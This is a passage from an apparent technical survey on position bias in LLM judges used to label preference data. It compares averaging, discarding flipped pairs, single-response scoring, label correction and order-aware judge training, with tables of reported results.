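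Abas and colleagues write that side flipping should help reduce and diagnose labeling errors. They don't explain how they combine the verdicts from the two orders, and the appendix section they cite for the protocol covers calibration measures instead. They tested how well the weighting handles wrong labels by reversing some labels at random. With 20% reversed, TUR-DPO kept 89% of its original win rate on school mathematics problems, compared with 81% for ordinary DPO. Random reversals are a rough substitute for position bias, which mostly affects close pairs, and the test doesn't show what side flipping contributes.

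### Scoring each response alone

A judge that is shown only one response at a time can't favour one position over another. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *LLM-jp-4* for a family of Japanese language models, and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a project led by Swiss institutions. In both pipelines, a judge scores several responses to the same prompt, and a program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lee and colleagues had earlier tried direct-RLAIF, a variant that skips the reward model and uses the judge's score as the reward during reinforcement learning.

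| Pipeline | Judge | Responses scored | Score for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | each response during training | expected rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
| LLM-jp-4 | gpt-oss-120b | 4 per prompt | whole number, 1 to 10 for helpfulness or 1 to 5 for safety |
| Apertus 1.5, fixed dataset (70B model only) | Qwen3-235B | from a pool of 24 models | average of four expected ratings from 1 to 5 |
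| Apertus 1.5, online DPO | Qwen3.6-27B | 12 per prompt for the 8B model, 8 for the 70B | helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 |

Liu and colleagues do not give position bias as a reason for scoring responses separately. Xu, Turki and colleagues justify their pairing rule with earlier findings that the gap between the two responses drives the benefit of training. Single-response scoring also takes fewer calls when there are many candidates. Scoring 12 responses takes 12 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 132. With only two responses, both methods take two calls.

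Whole-number scores often tie. When several LLM-jp-4 responses shared the highest or lowest score, the program chose among them at random. The expected ratings in the table make ties much rarer. To calculate one, a program multiplies each possible rating by the probability that the judge assigns to it and adds up the results:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_i i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that assigns about equal probability to 3 and 4 then gives a score of about 3.5, whereas a whole-number score would have to be 3 or 4.

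Liu and colleagues also filtered their pairs. For helpfulness, the higher score had to be above 6 and the two scores had to differ by at least 2 points. This removes close pairs, where a labeler comparing two responses would most often change its choice when their order is swapped. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to reduce length bias, which scoring responses separately does not remove. The finished datasets contain 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

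Lee and colleagues compared direct-RLAIF, in which the labeler scores each response alone, with standard RLAIF, in which it compares responses in pairs. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeler for both, human raters preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries 60% of the time. PaLM 2 XS flipped far more often than the larger versions, so avoiding pairwise comparison may have helped. But the result could also be due to direct-RLAIF scoring the policy's current responses, while standard RLAIF relies on a reward model trained on older ones.

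### The order of options in a rubric

Scoring one response at a time can introduce another kind of order effect. If the prompt lists a description for each possible score, the judge may favour options in certain positions on the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured this in six open models by rotating a five-point rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Without position bias, each position would receive 20% of the choices. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference, choosing the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

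The bias also affected which response ranked first. The researchers ranked four responses per prompt, once with the rubric in its usual order and once with scores averaged over ten balanced orders. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. That range includes the results for GPT-OSS-120B, which was the least biased judge on average and the one used for LLM-jp-4.

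These figures probably overstate how many training labels would be wrong. A fixed rubric order gives mostly whole-number scores, so several responses can tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders then separates them, so some of the changes may be broken ties. The average rank correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.65 to 0.85, which would mean that 8% to 18% of response pairs changed order if there were no ties. A pipeline that pairs the best response with the worst gets a reversed label only if those two change places, which should be much rarer than a change in which response ranks first. LLM-jp-4's two-point minimum gap makes such reversals rarer still.

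The effect may also be smaller when the prompt doesn't describe every score. In direct-RLAIF, for example, the summary prompt explains only that 1 is awful and 10 is perfect, so there is no list of options to reorder. However, when a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Telling the judges in the prompt to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale to the prompt reduced it to 66%. The researchers did not train a model on the scores, so the effect on a policy remains unmeasured.

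### How much a developer's choice reveals

A rule's popularity is weak evidence that it works, because developers may copy it from earlier work or choose it for convenience. The two averaging pipelines share a prompting method and two authors, so they aren't independent evidence for averaging. LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5 may use single-response scoring as much because of the number of candidate responses as because of any concern about order.

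Preference training raised the average benchmark score of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model from 49.3% to 54.8%, but that gain doesn't show whether the labeler's order rule helped, because it reflects the prompts, responses, judge and training method together. To isolate the effect of that rule, a developer would have to train the same policy on the same response pairs several times, changing only how the labeler handles their order.

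## How much training signal discarding removes

The discarding rule removes flipped pairs and pairs that the labeler calls a tie in both orders. A developer can easily count the removed pairs, but the effect of losing them is harder to determine because it depends on what the policy would have learned from them.

### How many pairs go

The table converts four of the flip rates given earlier into numbers of pairs. The last two columns show how many pairs a developer would need to generate to keep 10,000, and how many labeler calls that would take.

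| Labeler and pairs | Flip rate | Lost from 10,000 | Pairs needed to keep 10,000 | Labeler calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answers from different models | 18% | 1,800 | 12,200 | 24,400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers from one model | 25.0% | 2,500 | 13,300 | 26,700 |
| GPT-5-Chat, answers from one model | 43.6% | 4,360 | 17,700 | 35,500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answers from one model | 81.5% | 8,150 | 54,100 | 108,100 |

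GPT-4 had to choose a response, but the other three could declare ties, so their real losses would be somewhat higher.

Discarding removes more pairs from some tasks than from others. GPT-5-Chat changed its preference when the responses were swapped about twice as often on instruction-following as on mathematics, so discarding those pairs would turn an even mix of the two into a dataset that was 62% mathematics.

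Keeping the flipped pairs has a drawback too, since with random ordering their labels favour each response half the time. Suppose that 30% of pairs flip, and that 90% of the labels on the other pairs favour the better response. Across all pairs, 78% of labels then favour the better response. For a group of similar pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward between the better and worse responses equals the log-odds that the label favours the better one. This difference is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ without the flipped pairs and $\log(0.78/0.22) = 1.3$ with them. The flipped pairs therefore shrink the difference without changing its sign. Dropping them restores the larger difference, but the policy then trains on fewer prompts and responses.

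### Discarding single criteria instead of pairs

A swap test can also remove part of a verdict and keep the pair. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of computer programs in *CriterAlign*. A model first writes a list of criteria for the task, and the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compares the two programs on each one. If they tie on a criterion, the model tries to replace it with up to two narrower ones. The judge then repeats the comparisons with the programs in reverse order, and the pipeline drops every criterion on which the verdict changes. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and chooses a program or declares a tie.

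The researchers tested this on 3,785 pairs with human labels. Their table lists 75,177 criterion verdicts before the filter and 55,511 after it, a drop of 19,666, or 26%, but in the text they report that 25,464 were removed, or 34%. The figures may differ because the 75,177 verdicts were counted before the step that replaces tied criteria. If that step added 5,798 criteria, the filter started with 80,975 and removed 31% of them. Either way, an average pair kept about 15 of its 20 or 21 criteria.

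Judging by the table's percentages, the filter removed a third of the verdicts for the first program (from about 33,400 to 22,400), almost half of the ties, and less than 2% of the verdicts for the second program. A judge that favours slot 1 would produce this pattern, because when it chooses the program in slot 2 despite that bias, it will usually pick the same program after the swap. The first program's share of verdicts went from 12.9 percentage points above the second's before filtering to 1.7 points below it afterwards.

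The filter raised the judge's agreement with human labels only from 63.6% to 64.6%, a gain of about 38 pairs that could be chance. The final judge still read the programs in a single order, so its own position bias could have affected the result. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the labels. Because 93% of pairs lost at least one criterion, a developer who kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts on every criterion would be left with 7% of the data.

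### Experiments that removed doubtful labels

A direct test of the discarding rule would train two copies of the same policy on equal numbers of pairs from one pool, one using only pairs that passed the swap test and the other using a random sample. The experiments below identified doubtful labels in other ways, such as by disagreement between two judges, so they are indirect evidence about swap tests.

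The closest study is *When Data Is the Algorithm*, by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). They took five public DPO datasets and used a separate reward model to score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. They trained two models on each full dataset, and again after dropping the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the label. The table gives average scores across 14 benchmarks.

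| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | Qwen2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen2.5 7B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Filtering raised the average in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though it left less data. For most datasets, it removed about as many pairs as a swap test with a strong labeler would. The experiment has no control with the same number of pairs removed at random. Training lasted one pass through the data, so the filtered runs were shorter, and that alone could have changed the scores. A reward model can also catch errors that a swap test misses, such as a wrong label that the labeler gives in both orders.

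The same filter did worse when Djuhera and colleagues used it as the only step in building a mixture of all five datasets. Llama trained on that mixture averaged 51.7 and Qwen 57.8, both below their scores with unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell from 22.7 to 13.8. The reward-model filter did help when combined with steps that selected prompts by quality and type of task. With this full recipe, Llama and Qwen averaged 56.0 and 62.1 respectively, compared with 52.9 and 58.8 when the filter was left out.

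Filtering can reduce the share of one kind of task, as an early version of the mixture shows. It had a smaller share of information-seeking prompts than TuluDPO, and both models trained on it scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. The team then added back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 chosen to restore information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Llama's IFEval score rose from 79.4 to 81.1 and Qwen's from 77.3 to 79.9, both above their scores with TuluDPO. Discarding pairs that fail a swap test could cause the same problem if the flips are concentrated in instruction-following, as they were for GPT-5-Chat.

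### A much stricter filter

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include controls of equal size. Mistral 7B wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, 54,236 in all. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each score. The filter kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, and as a bad example if all three were at most 4. The scores also had to be close to one another. Only 1,871 responses (3.45%) passed.

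The team then trained Mistral with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 7.41 |
| All candidate responses | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| Random sample | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Highest helpfulness scores | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| Responses that passed the filter | 1,871 | 7.50 |

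With the same number of examples, training on the filtered set gave a score 0.40 points higher than training on the random one. But the original model scored 7.41, so most of that difference comes from the unfiltered data making the model worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the filtered data lowered the score slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80, while the other training methods lowered it to between 7.55 and 7.75.

Yao and colleagues also built preference pairs from the prompts that had both a good and a bad example. DPO scored 7.35 with these 742 pairs, compared with 7.08 with 10,000 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because only the 742 pairs consisted of Mistral's own responses.

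Some of this study's smaller steps are hard to interpret. Leaving out the fourth evaluator added only 172 examples but lowered the score from 7.50 to 7.24, a surprisingly large drop for a penalty of at most 0.15, which can matter only for responses right at a threshold. Filtering can also go too far, since results got worse when the team tightened the thresholds until only about 1% of responses passed.

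The evaluators scored responses one at a time, so position bias did not affect the scores. The lesson for swap tests is that a small set of labels with strong agreement can be more useful than a large set without it. However, the filter was far more selective than a swap test, and it required a wide gap in quality as well as agreement.

### Dropping responses on which two judges disagree

In reinforcement learning, a filter can be much milder. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions. (Shi and colleagues' study of position bias is a different paper with the same main title.) The policy wrote eight responses to each question, and two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored each response against a list of criteria. The training method, GRPO, raises the probability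 of responses that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. When the two judges' scores for a response differed by more than 30% of the scale, the program replaced that response's reward with the group's average, so the response had no effect on the update.

The filter removed about 5% of responses. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the policy scored 0.347 with the filter and 0.307 without it. The untrained model scored 0.257, and the best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339. The researchers tried several thresholds and report the best one, which may overstate the filter's benefit. On a science benchmark, where they repeated the training with five random seeds, the policy trained with their best combination of judges scored 0.412, and the one trained with the best single judge scored 0.406.

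Another experiment gave uncertain scores less weight without removing any responses, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges. The resulting policy scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. The comparison suggests that removing a few highly doubtful scores works better than reducing their weight.

A gain of this size from removing 5% of responses suggests that a few bad labels can cause much of the damage. The filter also removes less training signal than discarding a pair does. If it removes one of eight responses to a prompt, the policy can still learn from the other seven. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, discarding the pair removes the prompt as well.

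### Correcting labels instead of dropping pairs

A developer can also keep the doubtful pairs and change what the policy learns from them. PLC-DPO, the method by Cho and colleagues mentioned earlier, treats every label as possibly correct, possibly reversed or possibly a tie. The evidence comes from the policy itself. For each pair, the program computes the DPO margin $m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$ and standardises it to $z$, using a running average and standard deviation. It then calculates three weights that add up to one:

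$$q_{\text{correct}} \propto \pi_c\, e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{reversed}} \propto \pi_r\, e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_t\, e^{-|z|/\tau_t}$$

The constants $\pi_c$, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_t$ set the starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau_t$ control how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The loss for the pair is

$$-q_{\text{correct}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\text{reversed}} \log \sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\text{tie}} \log\bigl(1 + e^{|m|}\bigr)$$

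The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the DPO loss with the label reversed. The third is smallest at $m = 0$, so it discourages the policy from favouring either response. Training starts with plain DPO and adds the corrections later, mainly on pairs where one weight is much larger than the others.

PLC-DPO, which corrects labels, won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. ROPO, which combines filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels, nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback (59.6% compared with 60.7%) but averaged only 46.7% over all 57 combinations. Correcting labels was therefore more dependable across datasets than ROPO's form of filtering.

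Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, using a small Qwen model and four sets of test prompts. The complete method averaged 59.0% against plain DPO, compared with 57.6% without the tie term and 51.6% without the reversal term. Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs without correcting them gave 53.4%. Most of the benefit came from reversing labels, and treating pairs as ties added little.

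This supports keeping flipped pairs less than it first appears to. Correcting a reversed label is valuable when the pair has a clear winner, but most flipped pairs are close, so the right correction is usually a tie. The policy's margin is also an imperfect guide to which labels are reversed. When the researchers deliberately reversed 20% of labels, a reversed pair received a higher $q_{\text{reversed}}$ than an intact one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

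In another experiment, the researchers tested ties directly by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores, each still labeled with a winner. PLC-DPO's win rate over plain DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. Arbitrary labels on equal pairs evidently harm plain DPO, which is a reason to address flips. But the comparison doesn't include plain DPO with those pairs removed, so it can't show whether PLC-DPO's treatment of ties is better than dropping them.

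### Choosing which pairs to drop

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compared two ways of filtering 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labeled each pair. The simpler method dropped the pairs on which the annotators said they were least confident. The other, RGPO, estimates how reliable each annotator is. It starts with a guess at the true labels, measures how often each annotator matches them, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. It then drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

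The table shows win rates for Llama 3 8B after DPO. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the tendency of longer answers to win.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident pairs dropped | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The confidence filter helped on two measures and hurt on the third, while RGPO did best on all three. RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counted equally, so its results are not evidence for keeping more pairs. When Huang and colleagues left out the weights and kept only the estimated labels and ties, most of the gain remained, with a score of 45.4% on Arena-Hard. The weights alone gave 42.5%, less than plain DPO. The main benefit therefore came from better decisions about which response won and which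 pairs to drop.

RGPO relies on several annotators whose errors differ. One labeler's verdicts in two orders provide much less evidence, since the labeler can make the same mistake both times. A developer with several AI labelers could apply the same idea to them, which would give more evidence for each discard than a single verdict that flips when the order is swapped.

### Whether close pairs are worth keeping

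Swap tests mostly remove close pairs, and there are reasonable arguments for and against removing them. The labels on close pairs are unreliable, so training on them adds noise. But once a policy rarely gives bad answers, much of what it still has to learn is the difference between good answers and slightly better ones, and close pairs contain that information.

The statistical case for or against discarding depends on the labeler. The Fisher information of a label measures how much the label reveals about the content preference $d$. It equals $p'(d)^2 / \bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$, where $p$ is the probability that the label favours response A. The table applies this formula to the earlier model, with one verdict per pair and the responses shown in a random, unrecorded order.

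| Offset toward slot 1 | Equal responses ($d = 0$) | Clear preference ($d = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.087 |

Without position bias, a label on two equal responses carries more than five times as much information as a label on a clear pair, because the verdict on a clear pair is nearly certain in advance. With an offset of 2, a label on the equal pair carries only half as much information as one on the clear pair. Close pairs are most useful to a developer whose labeler has little position bias, or who can remove the bias by averaging probabilities. They are much less useful if the developer has only single hard verdicts from a strongly biased labeler.

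Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar dependence on the judge in reinforcement learning. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with eight responses per question. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, giving either true-or-false answers or ratings from 0 to 10. True-or-false answers often gave several responses the same reward. If all eight rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the question, just as it learns nothing from a discarded pair. Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

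Ratings produced a better policy than true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight with the weaker one, Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences were small. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-20B's judgments against the majority verdict of three larger models, its ratings were slightly less accurate than its true-or-false answers. Finer distinctions thus helped training despite the less accurate judgments, but only when the judge was reasonably capable. The judges saw one response at a time, so the study did not test whether a pairwise labeler's flips hide similarly useful distinctions.

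The size of the gap may also be the wrong thing to select on. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding that large gaps between the two responses work best and others favouring moderate ones. Their own explanation is that the quality of the preferred response matters most. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

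$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training therefore moves the policy towards responses that are common among the winners and rare among the losers. Changing the rejected responses has little effect if it affects only kinds of response that seldom win. In the team's experiments, better preferred responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Improving the preferred responses helped even when the quality gap stayed the same, so a pair's usefulness doesn't come from a wide gap.

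Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of an excellent response that never appears in the data. This is an idealisation, since real models generalise from one response to another, but it points to a risk in filtering by swap test. The test depends on the difference in quality between two responses, regardless of how good they are. It can drop a pair of excellent answers because the labeler can't separate them, and keep a pair with one poor answer and one worse. A developer can check for this by scoring each preferred response on its own and comparing the average score before and after filtering. If the average falls, the filter is removing some of the best examples in the dataset.

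## Training the labeler to ignore order

Averaging and discarding deal with position bias after the labeler has given its verdicts, and both need a second call for every pair. If a developer could train the labeler to choose the same response in either order, one call would be enough. Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that position bias came either from training data or from language models processing text from left to right. PINE changes how the model processes text, while other researchers have tried to remove the bias by changing what the labeler learns.

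### How training can create the bias

Models trained to compare responses, usually called judges, learn from pairs with a known winner. If the winner always comes first, a judge can be right every time by choosing the first response, regardless of content. Shuffling the order makes this strategy right only half the time, but it does not guarantee an unbiased judge.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small network, the evaluator, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The evaluator takes as input the internal activations of a frozen language model that runs its layers four times for each token, and outputs a score that is positive if the evaluator favours the first reply. Kirin swapped the replies at random during training, but always put the preferred reply first in the test. The first version of the paper reported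 95.2% accuracy.

Kirin later reran the test on all 8,552 pairs. The evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The evaluator chose the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs, so most of its apparent accuracy came from the order.

The first version had included a swap check, which missed the problem. Kirin scored 100 pairs in both orders and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two sets of scores, so a high score in one order went with a low score in the other. An unbiased evaluator would produce that pattern, but so can a biased one. With $d$ as the evaluator's preference for the reply that the person chose, and $b$ as its offset toward slot 1, the scores with that reply first and second are

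$$s_1 = d + b, \qquad s_2 = -d + b$$

Adding the same $b$ to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. With $b = 1.26$, a pair with $d = 0.5$ scores 1.76 and 0.76, and a pair with $d = -0.5$ scores 0.76 and 1.76. The scores move in exactly opposite directions, but all four are positive, so the labeler picks the first reply every time.

As with soft verdicts, scoring a pair in both orders separates $d$ from $b$. Kirin counted a pair as correct if $d$ was positive, and called the share of correct pairs order-independent accuracy, which was 64.7%. The table shows how the figures changed during training.

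| Passes through the training data | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Order-independent accuracy | Average offset $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The evaluator's ability to judge content barely changed after the first pass, while its offset grew and then disappeared. Kirin tested in a fixed order and so picked the most biased of the five saved versions as the best. A test in random order would have ranked that version last, at 57.1%. Kirin trained the evaluator only once, and it is far smaller than a language model, so these changes in offset may not be typical. But they show that a developer who shuffles the training data still has to measure the offset of the version they plan to use.

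### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

*JudgeLM* (2023) describes an early remedy. For each training example, the researchers added a copy with the two answers swapped, and swapped the scores in the GPT-4 judgment to match. They objected to the usual practice of recording a tie when the verdict flips with the order, because it requires judging each pair twice without making the judge itself more reliable.

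Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the second copy helps in *J1*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 22,000 synthetic pairs. In 17,000 of them, the worse response answered an altered version of a chat request, and in the other 5,000 it gave the wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Because the worse response in each pair was known in advance, a program could check every verdict.

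They trained the judge with GRPO, which here compares the rewards of several verdicts on the same prompt and makes the verdicts with above-average rewards more likely. One version was trained on each pair in a single random order. A second was trained on both orders and rewarded for each correct verdict. A third was also trained on both orders, but rewarded only if both verdicts were correct. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers.

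| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Right in both | Flip rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7%, 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| One random order | 58.3%, 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Both orders | 59.2%, 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 58.4%, 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |

The remainder consists mainly of pairs on which the judge was wrong twice, and may include some unusable verdicts.

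Adding the second order did not change the flip rate. The stricter reward lowered it by 8.1 points and reduced average accuracy by about half a point. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the other 3.3 points went to the remaining pairs. This 59% to 41% split is close to the judge's overall accuracy, so the judge had become more consistent without becoming better at recognising the better response.

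The reward helps explain this. When the judge can't tell two responses apart, always choosing slot 1 gets no reward, because it is wrong in one of the orders. Guessing separately in each order is right in both a quarter of the time. A rule that picks the same response in either order, such as choosing the longer one, is right in both half the time, even if length has nothing to do with quality. The reward therefore favors replacing position bias with a consistent guess, which may be a bias that doesn't depend on order.

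On JudgeBench, the flip rate was 27.7% for the version trained on both orders and 26.0% with the stricter reward. The judge scored 63.1% in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% in reverse without the stricter reward, compared with 52.3% and 64.6% with it. Training with the stricter reward had apparently changed which slot the judge favoured without removing the preference. Model size made more difference than the stricter reward on both benchmarks. A 70-billion-parameter judge trained on both orders without the stricter reward flipped on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

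### Combining comparisons with single scores

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. Swapping the order of the responses can't change which one this judge prefers, but the judge can give both the same score. The 8-billion-parameter version did so on 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs and scored the better response higher on 53.8%.

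Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that single scoring does better than comparison. Their single-scoring judge was right on 53.8% of pairs, while their most consistent 8-billion-parameter comparison judge was right in both orders on 43.9%. But much of that advantage comes from giving no credit for ties or flips. A judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped is still right in one of the two orders, and breaking a tie at random is right half the time. Counting ties as half right gives the single-scoring judge an accuracy of 58.5%, almost the same as the comparison judge's average of 58.3%. The single-scoring judge also scored the worse response higher on 36.8% of pairs.

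*FairJudge* aims to make the two kinds of judgment agree. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate written judgments based on explicit criteria.
2. The researchers used DPO on pairs of judgments. The preferred judgment followed the criteria regardless of answer order, length or formatting, and the rejected one showed a bias.
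3. They used GRPO to make the model's scores for single answers agree with its verdicts on pairs.

In the third stage, a program rewards the model's scores and verdicts for matching the same reference scores. It does not compare the scores and verdicts with each other, so any gain in agreement between them comes from both becoming more accurate.

After training, the judge's comparisons agreed with single scores 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. Its agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second training stage, which addresses order, agreement with those labels was 75.7%.

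Yang and colleagues measure how often a judge's comparisons match its single scores, but they do not report a flip rate, which is how often its verdict changes when the order is swapped. A judge whose comparisons always matched its single scores would never flip. At 65.5% agreement, many verdicts could still flip, and the figure does not show how many of the mismatches come from position bias.

### How sensitive trained judges can be

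Training a model to judge does not by itself make it ignore order. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five judges with each benchmark's responses in one fixed order and then in reverse. RRM and RM-R1, which other groups had trained, reason before choosing. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write a list of criteria for the prompt, then apply it to both responses. The table shows the benchmark on which each judge's accuracy changed most.

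| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy in the reverse order | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 29.6% | 75.8% | 46.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, based on Qwen2.5 | InfoBench | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.9 |
| RM-R1-7B, based on a DeepSeek distillation | InfoBench | 78.3% | 68.4% | 9.9 |
| Rubric-RM | FollowBench | 79.8% | 75.6% | 4.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | InfoBench | 86.1% | 87.9% | 1.8 |

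RRM-7B must have changed its preference on at least 46% of the PPE-IFEval pairs when the two responses swapped places. It scored 51.0% in random order, about the same as guessing, so a developer who tested it only in the favourable order would have badly overrated it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues developed Rubric-ARM by training two copies of Qwen3-8B in turn with GRPO, one to write the criteria and one to judge. They shuffled the order of the two responses whenever they trained the judge, and they credit the shuffling with much of Rubric-ARM's stability. However, they did not train a version without it, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the criteria or the rest of the training.

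A small change in accuracy also doesn't imply a low flip rate, because flips that make a verdict correct can offset flips that make one wrong. The *J1* judge trained on both orders differed in accuracy by only 0.8 points between the two orders on PPE Correctness, although 36.8% of its verdicts flipped. Rubric-ARM may rarely flip, but its largest change of 1.8 points isn't enough to show that.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran their trained judge, Rubric-ARM, on each pair in both orders. When labeling pairs for DPO, they kept only those with consistent verdicts. For online reinforcement learning, they averaged the two verdicts.

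### Training on the pairs that flip

The pairs that a swap test removes are also the clearest examples of where a labeler depends on order. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, used such pairs to train judges. They started with Chatbot Arena comparisons, which come with a human vote, and kept only those on which Llama 3.1 8B flipped. Their method, PA-GRPO, has four steps:

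1. The judge writes eight verdicts on a pair in each order, 16 in all.
2. Each verdict earns 1 point if it matches the human vote and loses 1 if it doesn't.
3. The program matches each verdict from one order with a verdict from the other. Both earn 1 point if they choose the same response, and both lose 1 if they don't.
4. The program compares each verdict's total with the average of all 16.

The fourth step matters most for a strongly biased judge. Suppose the judge always chooses slot 1. All eight of its verdicts are right when the better response is in slot 1, and all eight are wrong when it is in slot 2. Ordinary GRPO averages the rewards for each set of eight separately, so every verdict's reward equals its group's average and the judge learns nothing. When all 16 verdicts are in one group, the right ones have above-average rewards and the wrong ones have below-average rewards.

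The third step changes which mistakes reduce the reward most. The table shows the total reward for two matched verdicts, excluding small adjustments for length and format.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Accuracy reward only | *J1*'s stricter reward | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Right in one | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong in both | −2 | 0 | 0 |

PA-GRPO rewards a judge more for being wrong in both orders than for being right in only one. This strongly discourages verdicts that change with the order, but it also encourages the judge to settle on an answer that may be wrong.

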